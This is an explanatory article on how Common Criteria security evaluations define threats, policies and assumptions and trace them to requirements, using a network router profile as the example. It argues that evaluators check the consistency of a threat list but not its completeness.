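# Common Criteria threat statements and their third-party evaluation, with lessons for certifying AI threat documents

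## What a Common Criteria evaluation is and where it came from

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (Common Criteria, or CC) is an international standard for examining the security of IT products such as routers, smartcards and operating systems. A vendor writes down which threats its product should resist and how it resists them. A laboratory examines the product against that document, a certification body reviews the laboratory's report, and a product that passes receives a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the same standard as ISO/IEC 15408.

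Governments set the system up for their own purchases. Patel (2026), a former product evaluator at an American laboratory, points out in *SoK* that an agency buying a firewall or router has no practical way to audit its internals, so it relies on certification. AI developers now publish related documents that name the harms and attackers a safety assessment covers. The Common Criteria offers more than 25 years of experience, good and bad, with outsiders checking such statements.

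### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to sell a router to a government department. It first has to decide which part of the product the laboratory will evaluate. That part is the Target of Evaluation (TOE), which CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) defines as a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its guidance documents. (CCMB is the Common Criteria Maintenance Board, which maintains the text for the participating governments.) The company picks one hardware model, one firmware version and the administrator's manual, and leaves out the cloud dashboard it sells alongside them. Everything outside the TOE that the router's security depends on is called the operational environment. Here it includes the dashboard, the room where the router stands, the staff who run it and the server that collects its logs.

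Next the company writes the Security Target (ST), which states the security claims for this one product. It starts from the security problem definition (SPD), which has three kinds of entry. A threat identifies who might do harm, what they might do and what they would do it to. For example, an outsider on the network guesses the administrator's password and rewrites the router's settings. An organisational security policy (OSP) is a rule that the product or its surroundings must enforce whether or not anyone has named a threat for it, such as showing a legal warning on every login screen. An assumption is a condition of the environment that the evaluators take as true and do not test, such as the router being in a locked room.

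The company answers each entry with a short security objective and assigns it either to the router or to its surroundings. For each of the router's objectives, it picks security functional requirements (SFRs) from a catalogue. These are standardised statements of what a product must do, with blanks to fill in. One SFR requires the router to block an account after a certain number of failed logins, and the company fills in the number. A separate catalogue contains the security assurance requirements (SARs), which cover what design documents the company must hand over, how the evaluators test the product, and how hard they look for weaknesses. Vendors normally take SARs in a package called an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), numbered 1 to 7. The level reflects how deeply evaluators examined the product, so an EAL 4 router is not necessarily more secure than an EAL 2 router.

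The company may not have to write its Security Target from scratch. A Security Target can claim to meet a Protection Profile (PP), which is a reusable statement of threats and requirements for a whole category of products. The Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC) has produced one for routers and similar devices. The group's members include industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and academics, and version 4.0 of the document that accompanies the profile is dated November 2025 (ND iTC, 2025). Some profiles require exact conformance, meaning that the Security Target must contain exactly what the profile permits.

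The laboratory evaluates the Security Target first. CCMB allows the product to pass only if the target passes, since the evaluators would otherwise have nothing sound to test the router against. The evaluators follow a companion manual, the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM), which breaks the assurance requirements into work units, the smallest checks an evaluator must carry out and record. They then set up the router by following the company's manual. The result, an exact version with exact settings, is called the evaluated configuration.

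The evaluators then test the router. Patel describes evaluators presenting a device with deliberately broken chains of digital certificates and watching the network traffic to see whether it rejects them for the right reason. Evaluators also search for vulnerabilities, but the router only has to withstand attackers up to a certain strength. That strength is set by a score called attack potential, which reflects how much expertise, resources and opportunity an attack needs.

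The evaluators record their pass or fail verdict and the reasons for it in an Evaluation Technical Report, which goes to the certification body. If the certification body is satisfied with the laboratory's work, it issues the certificate. The Security Target and a certification report are made public, but the technical report stays private, so outsiders have only the two public documents to show them how the laboratory reached its verdict. CCMB puts certification outside the standard's scope and sets no requirements for the schemes that carry it out, which leaves governments a good deal of freedom.

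The company does not have to repeat all this in every country. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which has more than thirty member countries by Patel's count, governments accept one another's certificates. Since 2014 the arrangement has covered only evaluations against a collaborative Protection Profile, which is written by an international technical community, and other evaluations up to EAL 2. As an example of recognition in practice, the laboratory company atsec reports in *One year of EUCC* that 52 products it evaluated under the Swedish, Italian and German schemes appear on the US government's list of compliant products, 33 of them through Sweden.

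### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The first scheme of this kind was the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, under which vendors did not choose the threat. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, trace it to the early 1970s, when American government users had realised that commercial computer systems were insecure and were not getting better, because as soon as somebody fixed one hole, another turned up. The government commissioned a report from James Anderson, who recommended making the part of an operating system that enforces security small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely. This led to the Orange Book.

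The Orange Book sorted systems into classes (C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1) by how carefully their makers had engineered the mechanisms that keep classified information confidential. Engineers at the National Computer Security Center, a division of the National Security Agency (NSA), evaluated the systems. A vendor needed a government sponsor to have a system evaluated, and the evaluation often took two or three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market.

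The government had in effect settled on one threat for every system, which was that classified data would reach someone who should not have it. A vendor could aim for a higher or lower class but could not specify a different threat. As a result, a class meant much the same thing whoever had built the system. But the classes were little help for a product whose owners feared something else. A router's owner, for example, probably cares at least as much about someone taking over the device or disabling it.

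Europe responded with the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom drew up in the early 1990s. Government laboratories kept only the highest levels of evaluation, and vendors paid commercial laboratories to do the rest under government regulation. ITSEC also had no fixed list of features for each class. Evaluation started from a security target submitted with the product, normally by its vendor, so the vendor rather than the state now normally wrote the threat statement. The vendor could fit the statement to a product such as a router or a payment card, but could also get the threats wrong or leave out inconvenient ones, so checking the statement became a separate task.

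The Common Criteria merged ITSEC, the Orange Book and a Canadian standard, mainly so that companies selling to several governments would need only one evaluation. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the original recognition arrangement in 1998. Anderson and Fuloria, who are sceptical about much of what followed, see the result as a victory for the European model with one innovation, the Protection Profile. The authorities hoped it would extend evaluation beyond defence, increase the number of evaluated products and lower costs. Smartcards were one of the new areas, and a smartcard profile may be less about keeping data secret than about making the card hard to tamper with or copy.

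A profile lets someone other than the vendor set out the threats for a whole category of products before any particular product is submitted. But the standard does not require vendors to use a profile, and a vendor can still write its Security Target from scratch. Whether a product uses a common threat statement or the vendor's own depends on the kind of product and the country where the vendor applies.

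### The standard and its schemes in late 2026

The current version is CC:2022, which the arrangement's members published in November 2022. It is the first major revision since version 3.1 reached its final form in 2017. It has five parts instead of three. The EALs moved into the new fifth part, and the revisers added several practices that had developed around version 3.1, including exact conformance. Version 3.1 is being phased out on dates set by CCRA's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) and, for the European Union, by the regulation whose consolidated text is in EUR-Lex (2025).

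| Date | What ends | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | Starting most new evaluations under version 3.1 | CCRA |
| 31 December 2025 | Starting version 3.1 evaluations against profiles that demand exact conformance | CCRA |
| 31 December 2027 | Using a version 3.1 profile as the basis for a CC:2022 Security Target | CCRA |
| 31 December 2027 | Issuing European certificates under version 3.1 | EUR-Lex |

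Japan has already relaxed the second of these dates. Because the new collaborative profiles were late, the Japanese scheme says it will accept version 3.1 applications against the old ones until six months after each successor appears (JISEC, *CC/CEM*). CC:2022 is also still being corrected. Evaluators must apply the latest corrections, according to Common Criteria Portal's *Publications*, and CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) runs to 263 pages. In May 2026, ISO published another edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2026). Its contents page suggests that threats, policies and assumptions still make up the security problem definition. Last time, the arrangement published its own version after ISO's and then allowed years for the changeover, so a new ISO edition need not change laboratory practice soon.

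In the European Union, a common scheme called the EUCC is replacing the national ones. It builds on SOG-IS, an older agreement under which European governments recognised one another's certificates, often at higher levels than the worldwide arrangement allows, according to the first recital of the EUCC regulation, which Lexaris reprints. The Dutch national scheme stopped taking applications by 27 February 2025 and could issue certificates for one more year, according to TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) bears directly on threat statements, because it requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish the Security Target behind every EUCC certificate, at least in English. The Commission's reason is that nobody can understand the scope of a certification without it.

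The American scheme is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs. NIAP publishes its own Protection Profiles, and agencies can buy a product for national security systems only if it is certified against them. NIAP no longer uses EALs. As Patel explains, every product in a category is now evaluated against the same profile under exact conformance, so our router company would have no use for its own threat list there.

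### What the certificate means, word by word

Under CCMB's rules, if the router passes, its evaluation has met all the assurance requirements, and therefore "there is the specified level of assurance that the TOE meets the SFRs" as the Security Target sets them out. Patel adds that an accredited laboratory did the work following the CEM, and that a national scheme reviewed it. A pass therefore means something narrower than a buyer might suppose.

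CCMB defines "assurance" as grounds for confidence, which is much weaker than proof. The "specified level" is the depth of examination that the company or the profile set beforehand. The router may therefore pass and still have vulnerabilities, including some that the evaluators know about. CCMB calls a weakness a "residual vulnerability" if it cannot be exploited in the expected environment but could be used by an attacker with more attack potential than anticipated.

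The TOE is the chosen model with the chosen firmware, in its evaluated configuration. It excludes the cloud dashboard and next month's firmware. Catalogues of certified products often still list the product by name, and CCMB warns readers that a listing does not mean the whole product was evaluated. Patel notes that, in the worst case, a product can hold a certificate even though no evaluator examined its most-used features.

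Saying that the router meets the SFRs is a narrower claim than saying that it keeps attackers out. The laboratory can confirm that the router blocks an account after five wrong passwords. Whether five is few enough, and whether blocking accounts deals with the threat, depends on the reasoning in the Security Target. CCMB allows the owner to conclude that the router and its environment together counter the threats, but only the stated ones. The evaluators have not checked whether the department's equipment room has a lock. The standard also does not cover the inherent quality of the encryption algorithms or most of the department's rules for its own staff.

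The remaining phrase, "as stated in the ST", leaves much of the work to the buyer. CCMB warns that evaluators who apply the standard to irrelevant security properties, or use unsuitable methods, can produce "meaningless evaluation results", and it lists a few things buyers should check themselves. The department should compare the security problem in the document with its own, make sure that its premises and staff meet the objectives assigned to the environment, and confirm that its administrators installed the router and run it according to the manual. If any of this does not hold, CCMB says the department cannot rely on the assurance.

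## How threats, policies and assumptions are written and traced to requirements

Part 1 of the Common Criteria (CCMB, 2022) sets out the form of the security problem definition in a Security Target but leaves almost all of the content to the author. It calls the definition "axiomatic", meaning that evaluators start from the listed threats, policies and assumptions and do not examine how anyone arrived at them.

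A profile that lists either threats or policies can leave out the other, and assumptions are optional in both cases.

### The form of each entry

CCMB calls the three parts of a threat the threat agent, the adverse action and the asset. An asset is something its owner values, such as the router's settings. An adverse action damages whatever makes the asset valuable, usually its secrecy, correctness or availability. The agent can be one person, a group or a type of entity, and does not have to be malicious or human. CCMB's examples include hackers, computer processes and accidents.

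The author can optionally describe the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One of CCMB's sample threats is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who remotely copies confidential files from a company network. Another is a worm that seriously slows down a wide-area network. Both are valid, but evaluators can infer how strong an attacker the author had in mind only from the hacker example. "Hackers may attack the router" would be too vague, because without a specific action nobody can tell which feature of the router would counter the threat.

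An organisational security policy can come from the organisation that runs the place where the product will be used, or from a legislature or regulator. One of CCMB's examples is a rule that all products the government uses must follow the national standard for password generation and encryption. The rule includes no attacker or harm. An author can bring a whole outside standard into a Security Target by writing a policy that the product must meet it. The author must then make it plausible that the product's requirements fulfil the policy, and the evaluators can decide whether to check the standard itself.

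Assumptions can be about the premises, the people, connections to other systems, or parts of the product outside the TOE. For example, an author may assume that the consoles stand in a restricted area, that users will not write down their passwords, or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Assumptions may not cover how the TOE itself behaves. If the TOE is a router, the author may not assume that it encrypts its traffic correctly, because the evaluators are there to test that kind of claim. Evaluators do not test assumptions, but they may notice an unrealistic one when they read the document.

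The assumptions an author may make therefore depend on where the author drew the boundary of the TOE. Our router company left its cloud dashboard outside, so it may assume that the dashboard is secure. If it moved the dashboard inside, it would have to delete that assumption and let the evaluators examine the dashboard. CCMB requires authors to treat a third party's component as part of the environment if they cannot get the evidence needed to evaluate it. They must then add an objective that the component works as intended, but nobody in the evaluation checks whether it does.

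### Five entries from the router profile

ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025), for example, has eight threats, one policy and twelve assumptions, five of which apply only to virtual devices or to devices made of several components. Each entry's label begins with T for a threat, P for a policy or A for an assumption.

**T.UNAUTHORISED_ADMINISTRATOR_ACCESS.** An attacker tries to gain an administrator's powers over the router. The attacker might pose as the administrator, pose as the router so that the administrator connects to the wrong machine, replay a recorded session, or sit between the two and relay their messages. An attacker who succeeds could undermine the router and its network.

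**T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE.** An attacker supplies a doctored software or firmware update that undermines the router's security. Missing or weak cryptographic checks make this possible.

**P.ACCESS_BANNER** requires the router to display a banner with restrictions of use, legal agreements or other appropriate information, to which administrators consent by using the device.

**A.PHYSICAL_PROTECTION.** Nobody will attack the router physically. The profile accordingly has no requirements for tamper protection.

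**A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR.** The administrators are suitably trained, follow the manual and mean no harm. The router does not have to defend against an administrator who tries to break its security.

Both threats include an action and an asset, but the agent is just "threat agents", with no skill or budget given. A reader has to look at the assurance requirements to find out how strong an attacker the router should withstand.

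The assumption about administrators also narrows the threat of unauthorised access. The router has to deal with an outsider who takes over an administrator's session and disables its protections, but not with an administrator who disables them on purpose. Excluding administrators was a choice, since one of CCMB's sample threats is a system administrator who violates users' privacy.

Authors write the security objectives that address these entries in ordinary language, and CCMB wants a knowledgeable buyer to understand them. Ordinary language can be vague, and two vendors may describe the same feature differently, so translating the product's objectives into SFRs makes the claims more precise and easier to compare.

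SFR labels have a regular structure. In FIA_AFL.1, FIA is the class for identification and authentication, AFL is the family for authentication failures, and 1 is the component within the family. EXT marks a requirement defined in the profile because it was not in the catalogue. A suffix such as /Admin distinguishes one use of a component from another.

The current profile has no objectives for the router itself because ND iTC used a shorter method, explained below. To show every step of the tracing, the table takes those objectives from an older profile, the NSA Information Assurance Directorate's *Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2012). That profile was valid until August 2015, according to the page of the same name on sec-certs, an online collection of certification records. Everything else in the table comes from the current profile, and the SFR column lists only some of its SFRs.

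| Entry | Objective for the router (2012) | Objective for the environment | Main SFRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T.UNAUTHORISED_ADMINISTRATOR_ACCESS | O.TOE_ADMINISTRATION, O.PROTECTED_COMMUNICATIONS | None listed | FIA_UIA_EXT.1 (authenticate administrators), FIA_AFL.1 (react to repeated wrong passwords), FTP_TRP.1/Admin (secure channel for remote administrators) |
| T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE | O.VERIFIABLE_UPDATES | None listed | FPT_TUD_EXT.1 (trusted updates) |
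| P.ACCESS_BANNER | O.DISPLAY_BANNER | None listed | FTA_TAB.1 (show the banner) |
| A.PHYSICAL_PROTECTION | Not allowed | OE.PHYSICAL | None |
| A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR | Not allowed | OE.TRUSTED_ADMIN | None |

The bottom two rows have no SFRs because the evaluators do not examine the environment, so there is no point in translating its objectives into testable language. OE.PHYSICAL makes the customer responsible for meeting the assumption by providing physical security in proportion to the value of the router and its data.

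Including one SFR can require including others. FTP_TRP.1/Admin requires a secure channel for remote administrators and lets the company select the protocol. If the company selects IPsec, a common protocol for encrypting network traffic, it must also include FCS_IPSEC_EXT.1, which specifies how the router must implement IPsec. Many SFRs in the catalogue also have dependencies, which are other SFRs that an author must normally include. These links make it harder to forget a supporting requirement, such as reliable timestamps for a log.

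The update row shows what can go wrong in the middle of the chain. The 2012 objective is that an administrator can verify updates to be "unaltered and (optionally) from a trusted source". The simplest way to do this is to compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with one the vendor has published. But the Information Assurance Directorate concedes in the same document that a matching hash does not show whether the source can be trusted. An attacker who controls the download site can replace both the file and the hash. The 2012 threat was that a malicious party might supply a harmful update. If the vendor leaves out the optional trusted-source check, the objective covers only part of this threat, but the row still looks complete.

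### The coverage rules

CCMB's tracing rules can be written in symbols. Let T, P and A be the sets of threats, policies and assumptions. Let O be the objectives for the product, E the objectives for the environment and R the SFRs. An arrow means "traces to", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one".

| Rule | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Every threat, policy and assumption has an objective | ∀d ∈ T∪P∪A, ∃x ∈ O∪E: x → d |
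| Every objective traces to a threat, policy or assumption | ∀x ∈ O∪E, ∃d ∈ T∪P∪A: x → d |
| No objective for the product traces to an assumption | ∀o ∈ O, ∀a ∈ A: not (o → a) |
| Every objective for the product has an SFR | ∀o ∈ O, ∃r ∈ R: r → o |
| Every SFR traces to an objective for the product | ∀r ∈ R, ∃o ∈ O: r → o |

CCMB calls an objective or SFR that traces to nothing "spurious", and it must be removed. Several objectives can trace to one threat, and one objective can serve several threats. Every assumption needs an objective, and the product's objectives cannot trace to assumptions, so every assumption needs at least one objective for the environment. A threat can have objectives for the environment only, in which case the product does nothing about it and the document still satisfies every rule.

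The arrows show only that somebody has drawn a connection, so the author must also argue, for each threat, that achieving all the objectives that trace to it would counter the threat. The author must make a similar argument that the SFRs achieve each of the product's objectives. Sometimes one line is enough, as in CCMB's example of a threat that somebody reads confidential information in transit between A and B, with an objective to keep everything sent between A and B confidential. The argument for updates takes more work, as the optional check on the source shows.

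Real profiles sometimes get even the tracing wrong. In the 2012 profile, the Information Assurance Directorate wrote the tracing in ordinary prose to make the document easier to understand, with a list of SFRs after each group of objectives. No list includes FTA_TAB.1, the banner requirement, or covers the banner objective. By the rules above, the objective has no SFR and the SFR is spurious. The omission is harmless because the two obviously belong together, but a simple table would have exposed it.

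The rules cannot reveal a missing threat. Suppose a company writing its own Security Target deletes T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE. Its objective for verifiable updates then traces to nothing, so the company must delete it too, along with the SFR that served only that objective. The shorter document still satisfies all five rules, but the product is less secure.

The ban on spurious requirements may also encourage authors to work backwards from a product's features. A vendor that wants a feature certified has to find a threat or policy for it, and the easiest threat to write is one the feature already defeats.

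### The shorter route

Authors can skip the objectives for the product and trace each SFR directly to the threats and policies it addresses, which CCMB calls Direct Rationale. They keep the objectives for the environment because the assumptions still need them. Without the product objectives (O), the rules require each threat or policy to trace to an SFR or an objective for the environment, and each SFR to trace to a threat or policy.

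CCMB recommends placing the explanation directly under each entry, and ND iTC did so. Under the threat of a doctored update, for example, it lists FPT_TUD_EXT.1 for protecting updates, another SFR for vendors who use certificates to check signatures, and several on how administrators manage updates. The short form seems to be spreading in American profiles. The table of contents of NIAP's *PP-Module for IPS* (2025), an add-on for intrusion prevention systems, lists objectives only for the operational environment. A profile in the short form can claim conformance only to another profile in the short form, so families of related documents tend to use the same form.

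Direct Rationale removes the intermediate objective, a step at which meaning can be lost, for example if the objective makes checking the source optional. A reader can then compare the SFR directly with the threat. However, the objectives were the one place where a buyer could read in plain language what the product was supposed to do. Without them, the buyer has to interpret the SFRs with whatever explanation the author provides.

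In the network device profile that explanation is often thin. One threat is that an outsider uses failed or compromised security functions to change the device or its traffic without logging in. The whole rationale is a one-line statement that FPT_TST_EXT.1 contains the requirements for self-tests. A self-test might well detect a broken component, but the rationale doesn't explain why it would detect one that an attacker has tampered with, or what happens after a test fails. The SFR itself may cover both points. Many of the other lines also identify the relevant requirement without explaining why it is enough.

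### If everything holds

Once the tracing is complete, the Common Criteria allows a conclusion with two conditions. If the product satisfies all its SFRs and SARs, and if the environment achieves all its objectives, then there is assurance that "the security problem as defined in ASE_SPD is solved". (ASE_SPD is the label for the part of the standard that deals with the security problem definition in a Security Target.) The argument has two steps:

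1. If the router meets its SFRs, it achieves its objectives.
2. If the router and its environment both achieve their objectives, they counter every listed threat, enforce every policy and uphold every assumption.

The SARs, which are not part of either step, determine how much confidence the evaluators can have that the router meets its SFRs. Raising the assurance level therefore cannot add a missing threat to the list. A laboratory could spend another year testing the login screen without the department learning about a threat that the list omits.

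Under CCMB, an author can count a threat as countered if the measures remove it, but also if they only make it less likely to succeed or reduce the damage. Frequent backups qualify, and so does insuring the asset. Blocking an account after five wrong passwords sharply reduces how many guesses an attacker gets, and the author can argue that this is enough even though guessing is still possible.

The phrase "as defined" makes the whole conclusion depend on the author's list. Suppose a department mainly fears that somebody will read the traffic passing through its router. In the current profile, under A.NO_THRU_TRAFFIC_PROTECTION, ND iTC states that a standard network device gives no assurance about the protection of such traffic. The router could satisfy every requirement, and the conclusion would be true but of no use to this department. This limit is an odd thing to find among the assumptions,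 because the entry mostly describes what the router does not do. Only the matching objective adds that something else in the environment will protect the traffic.

The definition also changes between versions. The 2012 profile included the threat that leftover data from one user's traffic might end up in a packet sent to someone else, and it required routers to prevent this. The current profile has no such threat or requirement. A router could have "solved" its security problem under either profile, but only the 2012 profile required it to deal with leftover data.

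There is a good case for designing the conclusion this way. Any argument has to start from some premises, and a laboratory cannot know what every future buyer is afraid of. It can check that the answers follow from a stated problem, and buyers can then decide whether they have that problem. But the result then depends heavily on the people who write the list. CCMB warns in a note that the usefulness of an evaluation "strongly depends on the quality of the SPD" and adds that it is often worth spending significant resources on a good one. The note also refers authors to a separate ISO guide, but an author who ignores this advice can still pass.

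### Dorofeev's case for policies

Dorofeev, who had given several papers on smartcard evaluation, argued in *Policies vs Threats* that authors should state the security problem as policies rather than threats, because threats are vague and keep changing. He presented the paper at the 2009 International Common Criteria Conference in Norway. The standard allows an author to list policies and no threats.

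The network device profile gives his view some support. T.UNTRUSTED_COMMUNICATION_CHANNELS describes attackers targeting devices "that do not use standardized secure tunnelling protocols", and the remedy is to use such protocols, so the threat is really a rule in different words. "The router shall protect administrators' remote sessions with a standard secure protocol" would be shorter, and a laboratory would know exactly what to test. The banner policy traces directly to a single SFR, which makes it the simplest of the three table rows that have SFRs.

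Dorofeev had also tried the idea. He explains in *Conference papers and presentations* (2010) that the paper grew out of moving two product certifications to version 3 of the Common Criteria, for which he redesigned the approach to the security problem definition from scratch. He discussed the ideas with laboratories and certification bodies and took account of feedback from the Dutch and Spanish schemes. He reports that the audience liked the talk and that some joked it was "not controversial enough". This is decent evidence that evaluators and schemes could work with his approach, but it covers only two products and comes from the person who did the work. It also doesn't show whether buyers understood the resulting documents any better.

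Policies can omit the reasons for them. The banner, for example, might be meant to warn off intruders, to obtain consent to monitoring, or to give lawyers a notice on record before anyone is prosecuted. The right wording depends on the purpose, but the policy allows restrictions of use, legal agreements "or any other appropriate information". An evaluator can confirm that a banner appears but has little basis for judging whether it serves its purpose.

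This hardly matters for a banner, but it does for updates. Suppose an author replaces the threat of a doctored update with the policy "the administrator shall be able to check the hash of every update". The router could meet this policy, with perfect tracing, and an attacker who controls the download site could still take over the device. Readers can spot the weakness in the 2012 profile only because it states a threat they can compare with the objective, and a document made up entirely of policies would give them no threat to compare.

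A policy also has no threat agent, which removes another useful check. A Security Target has to explain why its SARs are appropriate. CCMB's example of a mismatch is a document that names a very capable attacker but calls for little or no vulnerability analysis. A reader can't detect this mismatch if the document names no attacker.

It is not clear that policies age better than threats. If a policy names an encryption algorithm, a product that uses the algorithm still satisfies the policy after someone breaks the algorithm. The profile's general threat, that attackers may exploit weak cryptography, would still be accurate and would now describe the product. Detailed threats go out of date quickly, as Dorofeev feared, but so do detailed rules, and a rule's failure is harder to notice if the document never explained the rule's purpose.

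Policies suit rules whose reasons lie outside the product. If the law requires a notice on every login screen, the router company must show one even if it deters nobody, and inventing an attacker to justify it would add nothing. For most other rules, an author can get much of the clarity that Dorofeev wanted by writing the rule as a policy and listing the threat behind it separately. The coverage rules allow the same SFR to trace to both.

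## Whether evaluators judge completeness or only consistency

Evaluators do more than look for contradictions in a threat statement, but they do not judge whether it lists every threat that matters. For each threat the author lists, they check that the entry has the right form, that the author has given a response to it, and that the response would be sufficient if it worked.

Laboratories follow the rules in a manual called the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM). The current edition, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), has 471 pages, and the work units for the security problem definition of a Security Target take up less than two of them. Protection Profiles have their own work units, which are worded almost identically but have labels that begin with APE instead of ASE.

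### What evaluators look for

The table covers the four work units for the security problem definition and the five that connect it to the security objectives.

| Work unit | What the evaluator looks for | What leads to a fail | What no work unit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE_SPD.1-1 | A description of the threats | No threats, unless all objectives come from policies or assumptions | Whether a threat is missing |
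| ASE_SPD.1-2 | An agent, an asset and an adverse action in each threat | A threat that lacks one of these | Whether the threat is likely or serious |
| ASE_SPD.1-3 | Policies in the form of rules or guidelines, with enough explanation to understand them | A policy that readers cannot interpret | Whether buyers need other policies |
| ASE_SPD.1-4 | Assumptions with enough detail for buyers to compare them with their own premises | An assumption too vague to compare | Whether any buyer's premises match |
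| ASE_OBJ.2-2 | A link from each objective for the product to a threat or policy | An objective with no link | Whether the author invented the threat to justify the objective |
| ASE_OBJ.2-3 | A link from each objective for the environment to a threat, policy or assumption | An objective with no link | Whether customers can achieve the objective |
| ASE_OBJ.2-4 | An argument that the objectives counter each threat | A threat with no objective, or a weak argument | Whether there are other threats |
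| ASE_OBJ.2-5 | An argument that the objectives enforce each policy | A policy with no objective, or a weak argument | Whether the policy is a good one |
| ASE_OBJ.2-6 | An argument that the environment's objectives uphold each assumption | An assumption with no such objective, or a weak argument | Whether the assumption holds at a real site |

The CEM explicitly prescribes a fail verdict only for the last three rows, where an entry has no objective at all. In the other rows, the evaluator gives a fail because they cannot find what the work unit requires. The author could often repair the fault by rewriting a few sentences, without changing the product.

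The CEM lists only the Security Target as evidence for these work units. The evaluator of our router company's threats does not have to consult reports of past attacks on routers, a public catalogue of attack techniques or the government department's own risk assessment. An evaluator who knows routers well might notice a gap, but would have no grounds in any of the nine work units to fail the document for it.

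A document with no threats can satisfy the first two work units, because under the CEM they do not apply if all the objectives come from policies and assumptions.

ASE_SPD.1-1 could be read as a test of completeness. It requires the evaluator to determine that the document describes "the threats that must be countered" by the product or its environment, which could mean all such threats. But the CEM gives no method for identifying those threats, and the evaluator has only the author's document to go on. The CEM does require a check for omissions when an author defines a requirement that is not in the catalogue. The evaluator then has to confirm that the author overlooked none of the requirement's dependencies. The CEM has no similar instruction for threats.

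### How much the author has to argue

Evaluators do use judgement on the objectives. Under ASE_OBJ.2-4, they decide whether achieving the objectives would remove the threat, sufficiently diminish it or sufficiently limit its effects, and whether each objective contributes to that result. Suppose a document lists the threat that somebody copies confidential files and answers it with an objective to make daily backups. The objective is linked to the threat and the document is consistent, but the evaluator should still reject the argument because a backup does not keep the files confidential. This tests the substance of the argument, but only loosely, since the CEM does not define "sufficiently" and two laboratories could disagree about the same argument.

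The author's written justification can be very short, though a table of links does not count as one. Where an objective merely states an intention to prevent the threat, Common Criteria's manual accepts a justification "as minimal as" the sentence "Security Objective X directly counters Threat Y". If the threat is that an attacker supplies a doctored update, and the objective is that the router shall prevent doctored updates, the sentence is true because the objective restates the threat as something to prevent. A reader learns nothing about how the router would prevent it.

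The difficult part then moves to the next step, ASE_REQ.2-16, where the evaluator has to determine that the security functional requirements (SFRs) would achieve each of the product's objectives. The CEM offers no one-line formula here. So an empty argument about the objectives may do little harm if the author argues properly about the SFRs.

Direct Rationale, the shorter route that skips the product's objectives, weakens this safeguard. In simple cases, the author may write only "SFR X directly counters Threat Y", so one sentence has to connect a technical requirement with an attack. This makes the thin explanations in the network device profile, such as the single line about self-tests, look less like carelessness. The evaluator must still be satisfied that the SFRs are sufficient, but a buyer sees only the sentence because the evaluator's reasoning goes into the private technical report.

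Under Direct Rationale, the evaluator fails a threat that has no SFR, whereas a policy can pass with only an objective for the environment. Read literally, the threat rule is stricter than the general tracing rules, which let an author leave a threat entirely to the environment.

### What tracing can reveal

Tracing can sometimes expose a missing threat. Suppose our router company includes an objective to protect the router's log from deletion but lists no threat or policy that explains it. Under ASE_OBJ.2-2, the evaluator notices that the objective traces to nothing. Common Criteria's manual gives three possible explanations: the author left a link out of the rationale, the security problem definition is incomplete, or the objective serves no useful purpose.

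If the definition is incomplete, the company can either add the threat that an intruder deletes the log to hide a break-in, or delete the objective. Both versions pass, and the CEM contains no instruction for the evaluator to prefer the one with the extra threat.

If the company never thought about the log, the evaluator has nothing to notice. The four possible cases look like this:

| | The author listed the threat | The author did not list the threat |
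|---|---|---|
| **The author wrote an objective for it** | The evaluator judges whether the objective is sufficient | The objective traces to nothing, so the author adds a threat or deletes the objective |
| **The author wrote no objective for it** | The evaluator fails the document | The evaluator has nothing to check |

Let T again be the threats on the list, and let T* be the threats the router really faces. The list is complete if T* ⊆ T, meaning that every real threat is on it. The tracing rules all apply to threats in T or to objectives and SFRs that the author wrote down. Leaving a real threat off the list can therefore break a rule only if the author kept an objective or SFR for it.

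Tracing thus finds missing threats mainly where the product already has a defence, which is where omitting them does the least damage. The dangerous case is in the bottom right cell of the table, where the threat and its requirement are both missing. For example, the threat of leftover data disappeared from the network device profile after 2012, along with its requirement. Tracing within the current profile cannot reveal the omission, so a reader has to compare the two editions. There may have been good reasons to drop the threat, but the evaluator of the new profile did not need to know them.

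### Where the threats come from

Part 1 of the Common Criteria standard, *CC:2022* (2022), explains why the CEM has no test of completeness. The process of deriving the security problem definition "falls outside the scope of the CC", and this applies to Security Targets, Protection Profiles and the add-on modules for profiles. The evaluator would carry out the same checks whether the author spent a month interviewing penetration testers or an afternoon copying a competitor's Security Target.

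The text uses words such as "complete" to describe how one part of a document relates to another. In Part 1, a security problem definition is "completely covered" once every entry has an objective, and dependencies between SFRs improve the "completeness" of a Security Target. A document can be complete in both senses and still omit the attack a buyer fears most.

The wording has changed little since version 3.1, judging by the passages from its 2009 revision quoted in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013). The purpose of evaluating the security problem definition is still to show that the problem is "clearly defined". The requirement to describe assumptions has the same wording in both versions, as does the guidance that any explanation for the chosen assurance requirements is correct as long as it contains no obvious inconsistencies. The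 revisers did not shift the focus of these passages from clarity towards completeness.

CCMB's October 2025 corrections do not obviously change what evaluators must judge either. The first sixteen entries for Part 1 run from clause 3 to clause 12 but skip clause 7, which contains the statement about deriving threats. Several entries affect threats, but they concern copying. For example, a Security Target that claims conformance to a functional package (a reusable set of SFRs) must reproduce the package's security problem definition unmodified. An author who claims conformance to a profile must also explain how the two security problem definitions fit together. The corrections to the CEM take up more than a hundred pages, so anyone who relies on the exact wording of a work unit should check it there too.

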